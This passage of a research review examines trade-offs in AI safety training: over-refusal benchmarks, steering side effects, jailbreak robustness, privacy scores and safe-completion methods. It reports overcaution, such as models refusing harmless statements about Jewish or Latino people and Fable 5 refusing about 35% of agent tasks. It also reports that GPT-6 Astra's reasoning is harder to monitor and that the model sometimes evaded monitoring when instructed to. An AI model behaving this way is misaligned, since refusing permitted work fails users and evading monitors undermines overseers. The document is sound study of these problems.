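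Chen and colleagues reduced over-refusal with a method based on this analysis, but that result supports the analysis only indirectly. The method edits the gradients from harmless prompts and leaves unchanged the gradients from harmful prompts, which supposedly cause over-refusal. It also adds a separate training objective that makes the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts more distinct.

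### Overlapping directions

A second family of explanations concerns activations, the lists of thousands of numbers that represent the text at each layer of a model. Researchers typically find the direction for a behaviour by averaging activations separately over examples with and without the behaviour, then subtracting one average from the other. Steering adds or removes this direction while the model runs.

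If the directions for two behaviours overlap, steering one behaviour should also change the other. Some overlap may be unavoidable, because a layer with 4,096 activations has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a model may need to represent many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent the extra features by using directions that are not all at right angles. On a sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles. If three directions are spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart, moving one unit along any of them also moves half a unit backwards along each of the others.

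Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured how far the effects of steering spread. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and scored nine perspectives with 18 datasets. The perspectives were refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. Their two main measures use each test's score, from 0 to 1, before steering (y) and after it (y′):

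Effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the tests of the target behaviour

Entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other tests)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. Raising a score from 0.80 to 0.84 achieves 0.04 of a possible 0.20, or 20%. Entanglement is the typical size of the unintended changes. If three other tests change by +0.10, −0.10 and 0, the average change is zero, but entanglement is √(0.02/3), or about 0.08.

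Because the changes are squared, an improvement raises entanglement as much as a loss of the same size. High entanglement therefore shows that steering changed other behaviours, but not whether it made them worse. In Llama, for example, one method both reduced hallucinations and improved some social behaviours, which raises entanglement but is not a trade-off.

Two methods of steering against hallucination improved Llama's accuracy on factual questions by roughly 50%, but almost no method worked on Gemma or Qwen. Steering models to stop contradicting a text supplied by the user was easier, but it also changed how much they agreed with left- or right-leaning opinions, moving Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Across models, the political shifts from hallucination steering ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right. The shifts were largest when the researchers turned off a filter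 that rejects settings that change a model's output on ordinary prompts too much.

The link between accuracy and political opinion seems to depend on how each model represents the two, since a general link would not easily explain these opposite shifts.

Steering against bias achieved at most 20% of the possible improvement, perhaps because the models already scored well. It still changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. Two aspects of fairness also conflicted in one Qwen experiment, where reducing stereotyped answers made the model worse at rejecting toxic statements about the same kinds of groups.

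Across all the steering experiments, including those that suppressed refusal, social behaviours and moral and political judgement changed most. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10 points in Llama and was about 5 in the other models, but it stayed below 2 for reasoning. The filter may have helped limit the changes in reasoning, since it rejects the most disruptive settings.

Siu and colleagues call their analysis "descriptive" and offer superposition only as a "candidate hypothesis". Because steering is an intervention, they established that changing the activations changed the other behaviours, but not why. A steering direction may contain more than the intended behaviour. For example, if the accurate answers used to compute it were also more formal, steering towards accuracy would make the model more formal too, even without superposition.

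Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested the overlap explanation in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For every pair among seven behaviours, Raj measured the cosine similarity of their directions, then steered one behaviour and measured the other. Over 1,176 such measurements, the correlation between similarity and effect was 0.29. When Raj compared only their sizes, ignoring sign, it fell to 0.04. Overlap therefore weakly predicts whether another behaviour will increase or decrease, but barely predicts by how much. Raj acknowledges that cosine similarity is a coarse measure, so a subtler kind of overlap could still matter.

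Overlap can also be helpful. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), the directions for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness tended to point the same way, and away from those for sycophancy and power-seeking. If overlap determined side effects, steering a model towards honesty would usually make it more harmless too.

### Weights that affect both fairness and privacy

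In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights behind a conflict between fairness and privacy. They scored fairness as the share of questions about social groups that a model answered without discrimination, and privacy as the share of requests for personal information that it handled properly. Another language model graded the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on both fairness and privacy examples raised Qwen2-7B's privacy score from 74.1% to 79.0% but lowered its fairness score from 66.8% to 54.2%.

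The researchers suspected "coupled neurons", by which they mean individual weights that affect both properties. They found them in four steps:

1. Multiply each weight by its gradient on fairness examples and ignore the sign. The result estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.
2. Do the same with privacy examples.
3. Select the weights that rank near the top of both lists, often only about one in a million from each list.
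4. Leave out any that matter to the model's general abilities.

They then set the selected weights to zero in the original model, without retraining. In Qwen2-7B, fairness rose from 66.8% to 75.0% and privacy from 74.1% to 84.5%. The paper reports these gains of about 8 and 10 percentage points as 12.2% and 14.0%, relative to the starting scores. Both scores also rose in the three other models they tested, and general abilities barely changed. Setting randomly chosen weights to zero did not have this effect.

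It is less clear what those weights do. If they supported fairness and privacy, removing them should have made both worse. The selection ignores the sign, so it cannot distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. The altered models used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. Removing the weights may therefore have made the models more cautious, which would raise both scores, much as learned agreeableness can move several scores at once. Measuring how often the altered models refuse harmless questions on the same topics would help settle this.

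The experiment also does not establish that these weights caused the loss of fairness during fine-tuning. A researcher could test that by holding them fixed while training a model for privacy and seeing whether fairness still falls. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly explored how to address the conflict during training.

Truthfulness and safety may also share components. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) found attention heads in Llama-3-8B that influence both, and switching them off weakened the model's safety.

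### A collapse after distillation

Distilling a small model from a stronger one can change its activations. *aiXamine* measured adversarial robustness on short language tasks with altered wording. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9, and a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. The score fell much less for a version made with another distillation method, IDA.

The researchers gave 50 altered prompts to each model and compared the activations in the last layer. The average cosine similarity to the original Llama was 0.09 for the R1 version and 0.83 for the IDA version. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 0.07 and 0.53.

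Their explanation is that R1 distillation makes a model overconfident. The small model learns only from text the stronger model wrote, and its loss on each word is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that word. This loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99, so training pushes p towards 1. An overconfident model may switch abruptly from one answer to another when the input changes slightly. A further stage of training, in which the small model writes its own text and learns from the stronger model's probabilities for it, could prevent this, but R1 distillation omits that stage.

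This argument is plausible, but the similarity scores show only that the R1 version processes these prompts very differently from the original. They do not show that it is overconfident or that overconfidence caused the errors. The two distillation methods may also differ in ways other than the extra stage, so a proper test would repeat one method with and without that stage.

The score of 2.6 is suspiciously low, because the tasks offer two or three possible answers and guessing would score about 33 to 50. The model probably failed to give answers that could be scored. The limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may have cut off its reasoning. Another model distilled from R1, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6, so distillation from R1 does not always cause such a low score.

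### Predicting side effects in advance

An explanation that identifies the real cause should predict side effects before they happen. Cai and colleagues computed their conflict scores before training, then trained each quarter of the heads separately. Quarters with higher scores generally lost more capability for each point of safety gained, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.95, though each correlation is based on only four data points. Overlap between directions was a much weaker predictor in Raj's experiment. So far, superposition and overconfidence have only been used to explain side effects after they were observed.

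Gradient conflict, combined with a measure of how much each component matters, is the best-supported explanation for what models lose in safety training. It cannot explain the side effects of steering, because steering leaves the weights unchanged.

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Results often differed between models of similar size but were more consistent within a model family. Siu and colleagues found that the steering methods ranked similarly in three sizes of Qwen, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which suggests that a developer could learn something about a larger model by testing a smaller one from the same family.

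## Comparisons across released models

Outside researchers cannot retrain most frontier models or look inside them, but they can ask many released models the same questions and compare the scores. These comparisons cover far more models than training experiments do, though they can show only that two properties are associated, not that improving one worsens the other.

In a 2024 comparison by Cecchini and colleagues, one of the three studies behind the AI Index's claim, GPT-4 came first on robustness and accuracy, and Llama 2 came first on avoiding toxic text. Two models leading on different tests is weak evidence of a trade-off. Two much larger studies from 2026 examined whether models that resist harmful requests also refuse more harmless ones. Both used XSTest and a newer suite called OR-Bench, but one found a moderate tendency and the other found almost none.

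### How XSTest and OR-Bench detect over-refusal

Röttger and colleagues wrote the safe prompts in XSTest by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Each type resembles a dangerous request in a different way. One type uses words with two meanings, another is about violence in a video game or a sport, and another is about a fictional character's private details. They then made small edits to the safe prompts to create the dangerous ones, so a model has to understand the whole question to tell the two kinds apart.

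With its original standing instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts in which the setting makes violent words harmless, such as a question about killing someone in the game *Call of Duty*, but only 3 of the 25 that asked for public information about public figures and institutions. Röttger and colleagues concluded that models react to particular words instead of the meaning of the sentence, perhaps because words such as "killing" were rarely harmless in the safety training data.

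They read every answer themselves and classified it as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, or about 60% if partial refusals are included. A program that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" counted 13.2% of GPT-4's answers as refusals, compared with 8.4% when they read the answers themselves. For example, the program misclassified an answer about disposing of a dead hamster because it began with condolences.

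*OR-Bench* (2024) automated prompt writing. It generated 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and removed duplicates. It then rewrote each request as five prompts meant to sound risky but be harmless, and used an automatic moderator to discard those that were still unsafe. About 80,000 prompts remained. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of them, and Claude 2.1 refused 73%.

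Newer models refused far fewer prompts, so the creators also released a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several of the largest or newest models had refused. This subset distinguishes between good models better than the full set does. However, if the moderator wrongly passed some unsafe prompts, they are likely to be in the hard subset, because several models would refuse them. Some refusals on it may therefore be reasonable.

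### A moderate trade-off among 121 models

*aiXamine* covers 121 models and 46 tests, grouped into nine "services" such as code security, fairness and privacy. Each service has a score from 0 to 100, and higher is always better, so a higher over-refusal score means that a model refuses fewer harmless prompts.

This score had a correlation of −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20) with jailbreak robustness, which is resistance to prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The tricks include role-play, coded text and a second language model that keeps rewriting its request. The correlation with safety alignment, a score based mostly on plainly harmful requests, was weaker, at −0.22.

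Squaring −0.39 gives 0.15, so differences in jailbreak robustness account for about 15% of the variance in over-refusal scores. Someone who used one score to predict the other would reduce their typical error by only about 8%. The scores of individual models show how much room this leaves:

| Model | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 |
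| gpt-oss-120b | 91.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.5 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 94.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 beats its predecessor on both of these scores, by 28 and 15 points. Among the best models in the table, however, the more robust models do worse on over-refusal, and the loss per point of robustness grows as robustness rises. GPT-5 mini is 20 points more robust than Gemini 3 Flash and 6.5 points worse on over-refusal. Qwen3.5-27B is only one point more robust than Claude Haiku 4.5 but nearly three points worse on over-refusal.

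The confidence interval is probably too narrow because the models are not independent. Five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 4 to 122 billion parameters, count as five models but provide little more information than one, because they all score between 98 and 100 for robustness and between 78 and 80 for over-refusal.

The choice of over-refusal test matters even more. The score averages four tests, and gpt-oss-120b gets 92.2 on XSTest but 14.8 on OR-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 gets about 81 on both, so it appears to over-refuse more than gpt-oss-120b on XSTest but less on OR-Bench.

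*aiXamine* lists the score on each test for the 20 models with the best overall results. Among these models, jailbreak robustness correlates at about −0.66 with the OR-Bench score but +0.19 with the XSTest score. Including only the best models exaggerates negative correlations, since a model that is weak on one test must be strong on others to make the list. But that should affect both tests, so it does not explain why only one shows a trade-off.

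Two features of the tests may explain this. The XSTest score covers all 450 prompts, including the 200 dangerous ones, so it partly rewards refusal. Most of the 20 models also score between 88 and 94 on it, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. The OR-Bench score is based on 1,319 prompts, apparently the hard subset, where the line between harmless and harmful is least clear. The results suggest that models that resist jailbreaks tend to refuse borderline requests more often. The evidence that they also refuse ordinary requests more often is much weaker.

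### Privacy and the change from one generation to the next

In *aiXamine*, privacy was nearly unrelated to most other properties. Its correlations with the other eight scores averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six were not statistically significant. The main exception was safety alignment, at +0.38. Models that handled harmful requests better also tended to protect private information better, and this relationship was about as strong as the trade-off between robustness and over-refusal.

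The researchers conclude that ordinary safety training does not address privacy. Another possible reason for the weak correlations is that the privacy score averages very different tests, and such an average will probably correlate weakly with any other measure. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 98.6 when someone asks it for personal details such as bank information, but 2.0 on part of a test about email addresses.

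They also compared older and newer models from seven families:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in overall score | Change in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | +3.8 | −21.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Llama 4 17B-16E | +1.2 | −13.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | +3.3 | −6.8 |
| Gemma 2-27B | Gemma 3-27B | −2.8 | −4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +4.9 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.8 | −0.2 |
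| Grok 3 mini | Grok 4 Fast | +2.6 | +1.0 |

Privacy fell clearly in five model families, barely changed in Gemini and rose slightly in Grok. The researchers write in a heading that advancing capability "degrades privacy", but they add that the exceptions are evidence against an inherent trade-off.

Two details make the largest fall look less alarming. The paper calls the newer model "GPT-5", but its researchers tested GPT-5 mini, so the comparison is between a full-sized model and a smaller one. Almost all of the fall also comes from one of the four privacy tests, which prompts the model for email addresses from a public archive of messages from the energy company Enron. GPT-4o scored 96 on this test, averaged over its two versions, and GPT-5 mini scored 10. That difference alone lowers the four-test average by 21.6 points. The two models scored within two points of each other on each of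 the other three tests.

A low score on the Enron test may not mean that a model has memorised private data. Company email addresses usually follow a pattern, so a capable model that sees five examples can often guess the sixth. The results for Claude fit this explanation. Without examples, the score rose from 76 to 91.5 between the two generations, but with five examples it fell from 50 to 2. The newer model seems better at both withholding an address and completing a pattern.

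The other large fall also depends on which models are compared. Llama 4 scores 13.5 points below Llama 3.2-3B, a much smaller model, but about the same as Llama 3.3-70B (74.5 against 74.4). Newer models on the same leaderboard also reverse some of the losses. Gemini 3 Flash scores six points higher for privacy than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemma 4-31B scores slightly higher than Gemma 3-27B. The data support the claim that many updates did not improve privacy and that some made models more likely to supply email addresses, but they do not show a steady decline in privacy.

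### Almost no trade-off among 21 models

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied 21 models with public weights. They collected more than 7 million answers using the full OR-Bench set, XSTest and two collections of text about social groups. Language-model judges labelled each answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, and these labels were used to calculate each model's rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance.

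The two rates had a correlation of −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusing more harmless prompts tells an evaluator essentially nothing about how a model handles harmful ones. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, in percent, where lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
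| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04 | 13.79 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused very few harmless prompts and gave almost no unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, refused 14 times as many harmless prompts without being measurably safer. The benchmark has only 655 harmful prompts, of which Qwen answered about one unsafely and Llama about two.

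The paper's full table lists 22 models, one more than its text mentions. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-32B matches or beats 19 of the other 21 on both over-refusal and harmful compliance. Only Mistral-7B and a DeepSeek model refused fewer harmless prompts, by about a tenth of a percentage point, and both answered around one in seven harmful prompts unsafely. Low over-refusal and low harmful compliance are therefore compatible for the plainly worded requests in this test.

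Developers can also change the balance between over-refusal and unsafe answers from one release to the next. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by two thirds, while unsafe answers rose by about half. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, three successive Llama models of similar size refused 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one of the collections about social groups, although they describe refusal behaviour as stable within a model family.

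### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

In both studies, a negative correlation means that models better at one task tend to be worse at the other. One study measures success and the other measures failure, but this doesn't affect the sign, because converting both failure rates to success rates leaves the correlation unchanged.

A correlation from 21 models is very imprecise. The usual method for a 95% confidence interval converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts the results back. With r = −0.032 and n = 21, z is −0.032 and the margin is 0.46, which gives an interval for r from about −0.46 to 0.41. This interval contains −0.39, so the smaller study cannot rule out the trade-off found in the larger one and is not good evidence that the two failures are independent.

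The near-zero figure also depends heavily on one model. Airavata-7B, which was built for Hindi speakers, gave many unsafe answers but also refused 41% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. No other model refused more than 12%. Excluding Airavata changes the correlation on OR-Bench from −0.02 across all 22 listed models to −0.38, almost the same as in *aiXamine*.

Dropping an inconvenient model after seeing the results is poor practice. A rank correlation keeps the model but limits its influence, because it uses only the order of the models, so Airavata's 41% counts only as the highest rate. With all 22 models included, the rank correlation is about −0.32. With so few models, that is still compatible with no relationship, but it fits a moderate trade-off better than the published figure does.

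The studies also measured different things. OR-Bench's harmful prompts are mostly direct requests, so the closest comparison in aiXamine is its −0.22 correlation for safety alignment, rather than its result for jailbreak robustness. The harmless prompts differed too. Llama 3.3-70B refused 0.26% of those in the full OR-Bench set but failed on 5% of those in aiXamine. If resisting jailbreaks mainly makes a model refuse some borderline harmless requests, a test made up mostly of easier prompts could miss this effect.

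Unreliable scoring pulls correlations towards zero as well. Al Hasan and Biswas compared the scores from two judge models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. For over-refusal, the judges' results had a correlation of 0.99, but for harmful compliance only 0.36. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% on the collection about social groups, and the other put it at 1.12%. Treating the agreement between judges as the reliability of each measure gives a rough estimate of the effect:

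observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(0.99 × 0.36)

The square root is about 0.6, so a true correlation of −0.39 would appear as about −0.23. One of the researchers reportedly reviewed 50 disagreements between the judges and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These counts can't both be right, because a reviewer can side with only one judge in each disagreement, so the check doesn't settle which judge was better.

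General capability could hide a trade-off in both studies. A more capable model is better at working out what a request means, which should help it refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.5 with success at each task, and the two successes have an observed correlation of −0.03. Among equally capable models, the correlation would then be

(−0.03 − 0.5 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.5²) = −0.37

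The 0.5 is invented, and neither study made this adjustment, but the models certainly differed in capability. In aiXamine, Qwen3.5's overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but was only three points higher at 27 billion.

Together, the two studies make a weak to moderate association more likely than none. Neither is evidence of a limit. The strongest evidence against a limit is the Qwen-2.5 models' results on direct requests, but that study did not test those models with jailbreaks.

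### Refusing harmless prompts about particular groups

An average over-refusal rate can also hide a conflict between safety and fairness. A model that avoids hateful text by refusing to discuss a group becomes less useful to members of that group.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured refusals using ToxiGen, roughly 250,000 machine-written statements about 13 groups, half of them hateful and half harmless. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, but 11.5% of those about Latino people and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. In one example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might be discriminatory.

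A model may refuse more statements about one group than another only because more of them are hateful. Suppose a model refuses 60% of hateful statements and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they concern. If 70% of the statements about one group are hateful but only 30% of those about another, the model will refuse 45% of the first set and 25% of the second. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculated each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of hateful and harmless statements. In their table, this changed the rates by about one percentage point at most. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B do not have this problem because they cover only harmless statements.

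Again, the conflict looks avoidable. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 3.3% of the harmless statements, less than half Llama-3.1-8B's rate, and also gave fewer unsafe answers to the hateful ones.

Their other claim about fairness, that models protect disabled people less well, has much weaker support. Airavata-7B gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, about twice its average. But it was the only one of the 22 models whose rate was clearly highest for a disability group. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for people with mental disabilities.

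### What developers report about current models

Most models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. For newer models, the main sources are system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. System cards usually compare a model with its predecessor. This is more informative than comparing models from different companies, but the two still differ in many ways besides safety training.

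OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other. Astra handled harmful requests more safely and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI tested the model on harmful requests without the extra safeguards it normally has, so the results describe the model itself.

The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because OpenAI built the test of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Jailbreak tests have the same problem, since attacks devised against older models will work better on those models. In OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain is probably real, because Astra also did better against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training.

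OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets the company put more of the burden of caution on the people most likely to misuse the model. Flagging users is a way of finding out who is asking, a solution that the proof about public advice does not rule out.

Monitorability, another safety property, got worse. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI does not attribute this change between generations to safety training in the card, so it is not an established side effect of that training.

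The results in Anthropic's cards are more mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to a high proportion of single harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But it found a trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5 in one area, coding tasks related to cybersecurity, where the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. This conflict is unsurprising in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often need the same information.

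In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal on topics related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The models did somewhat worse than earlier ones in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says it largely corrected this decline by changing the standing instructions in its own app.

Outside testers got very different results with Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI found that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and sometimes handed a task to the older Claude Opus 4.8 midway through.

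Both accounts can be true, because they cover different topics and because a model is only part of the product. Anthropic also uses classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content and can block an exchange even when the model would have answered. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin in cybersecurity for the later Fable 5.1, and that the classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's.

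Even an accurate classifier can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 out of a million requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Whether the classifier is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 99 could do, but testing the model without it would not show any of the wrongly blocked requests.

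## Attempts to improve two properties at once

To find out whether better training would avoid a conflict between two properties, researchers have to try to train a model that does well on both, because comparing released models cannot settle the question.

Suppose a model scores 80 for safety and 70 for usefulness, and a new method raises those scores to 90 and 80. The old model was clearly not at a limit where improving one property must worsen the other, because the method improved both. The new model may still be at such a limit. Its scores don't show whether another five points of safety would leave usefulness unchanged or lower it by thirty points.

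Whether a method appears to avoid a trade-off also depends on the baseline. Suppose ordinary safety training raises a model's safety score from 40 to 98 and lowers its reasoning score from 60 to 20, while a new method reaches the same safety score and lowers reasoning only to 45. The new method is better than ordinary training, but the model still scores 15 points lower on reasoning than it did before any safety training. The result shows that ordinary training reduced reasoning more than necessary, but it does not show that safety can be improved without reducing reasoning.

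### Three ways to train for two goals

In the earlier example of conflicting gradients, the gradient was gA = (3, 1) for refusing harmful requests and gB = (−2, 1) for algebra, so training only on refusal made the model worse at algebra.

The simplest remedy is to train on a weighted sum, loss A + λ × loss B, whose gradient is gA + λgB. The weight λ determines who pays:

| λ | Combined gradient | Change in loss A | Change in loss B |
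|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | −0.075 | +0.025 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 1.5 | (0, 2.5) | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 2 | (−1, 3) | 0 | −0.05 |

Any weight between 1 and 2 improves both properties. This would be impossible if the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, as with gB = (−6, −2), because every small step that lowered one loss would raise the other. Even then, the limit would apply only to small steps from one particular set of model weights. A model trained on different data might do better on both.

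In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six small reasoning models on a weighted sum of two losses. One loss rewards good answers, and the other rewards an early internal decision about whether to refuse. One kind of automated jailbreak succeeded 44% to 69% of the time against the original models and at most 4% of the time after training. They report that the models reasoned about as well as before.

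Choosing the model with the highest weighted sum of two scores can rule out good compromises. Suppose a developer could build three models, with safety and usefulness scores of (95, 60), (80, 75) and (70, 95). Neither of the other models beats the middle one on both scores, but no choice of weights gives the middle one the highest total. A developer who instead requires a safety score of at least 75, and then maximises usefulness, will choose the middle model.

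In constrained training, the developer sets a ceiling d on harm C and maximises usefulness U below it. The algorithm maximises U − λ(C − d), raising the multiplier λ while harm is above the ceiling and lowering it towards zero while harm is below. The developer chooses an acceptable level of harm instead of guessing how heavily to weight harm against usefulness. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, handled safety this way, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025).

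Gradient projection removes only the part of one gradient that conflicts with the other:

gA − (gA·gB)/(gB·gB) × gB = (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2)

The dot product of (1, 2) and gB is zero, so to first order the step no longer worsens loss B. It still lowers loss A, but by 0.05 instead of 0.10. The weighted sum with λ = 1 gives the same step. Projection amounts to a weighted sum that recalculates its weight at every step, and it does not change gradients that do not conflict.

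Sun and colleagues use projection in SAVeR², their method for making reasoning models safer. They proved that the remaining loss of reasoning ability is at most a constant times the sum of (step size × update length)² over all steps. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves this bound, if the updates are otherwise similar. But the guarantee covers only the reasoning examples used to compute the gradient. To keep more of the safety gradient, SAVeR² selects the reasoning examples that conflict with it least, which leaves out the ones that most need protection.

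### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI trained its earlier reasoning models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show that this decision can change with the wording of the request. The o3 model gave full technical details in response to a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a blunter question that asked for the same details.

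Safe-completion training scores each answer with two reward models. One rates helpfulness (h) and the other rates safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and the answer's reward is h × s. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative. For example, a dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 would earn 0, a bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 would earn 0.1, and a general explanation with safe suggestions, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, would earn 0.6. If the reward were the average of h and s, the dangerous answer would earn 0.5, almost as much as the refusal's 0.55.

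Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and for malicious requests the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale.

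Part of that last gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice at least one point more. A model that learns to add advice will therefore score higher even if the person asking gets nothing they wanted. A separate test on requests related to illegal activity is more convincing, because the human reviewers used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's more helpful in 30%.

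The safe-completion version was slightly less safe in one area, malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. Its unsafe answers were generally less severe. OpenAI also used the method in GPT-5. On prompts related to biological weapons, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 43% of o3's. Those two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

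*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested the underlying strategy on 20 models from several companies, using 115 sets of prompts. Each set had a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. When a request was ambiguous, answers that stayed on the risky topic but gave only general information were often still unsafe, because an overview can reveal a weak point without giving instructions. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often. For example, a model asked how scammers get past a bank's identity checks could help the user protect an account instead.

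When a model answered both the harmless and the ambiguous version of a prompt safely, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking of models is less reliable because GPT-5.4, which came first, also wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came second, also graded the answers.

### Reducing the safety tax

As described earlier, restating safety examples in a model's own words recovered much of the reasoning ability that s1.1-7B lost in safety training. Xie and colleagues also tried this on s1.1-32B, and on s1.1-7B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. All the safety examples came from DirectRefusal, the set with one-sentence chains of thought.

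| Model and training | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| s1.1-32B, original examples | 47.0 | 97.0 |
| s1.1-32B, restated examples | 60.1 | 93.9 |
| s1.1-7B, before safety training | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| s1.1-7B, original examples with LoRA | 58.0 | 38.3 |
| s1.1-7B, restated examples with LoRA | 59.2 | 98.7 |

In the larger model, restating the examples recovered 13 of the 21 points lost but reduced safety by 3 points. Most of that reduction came from a jailbreak test, where the share of safe answers fell from 92% to 82%. Neither version is better on both measures, but most developers would probably prefer the one with restated examples.

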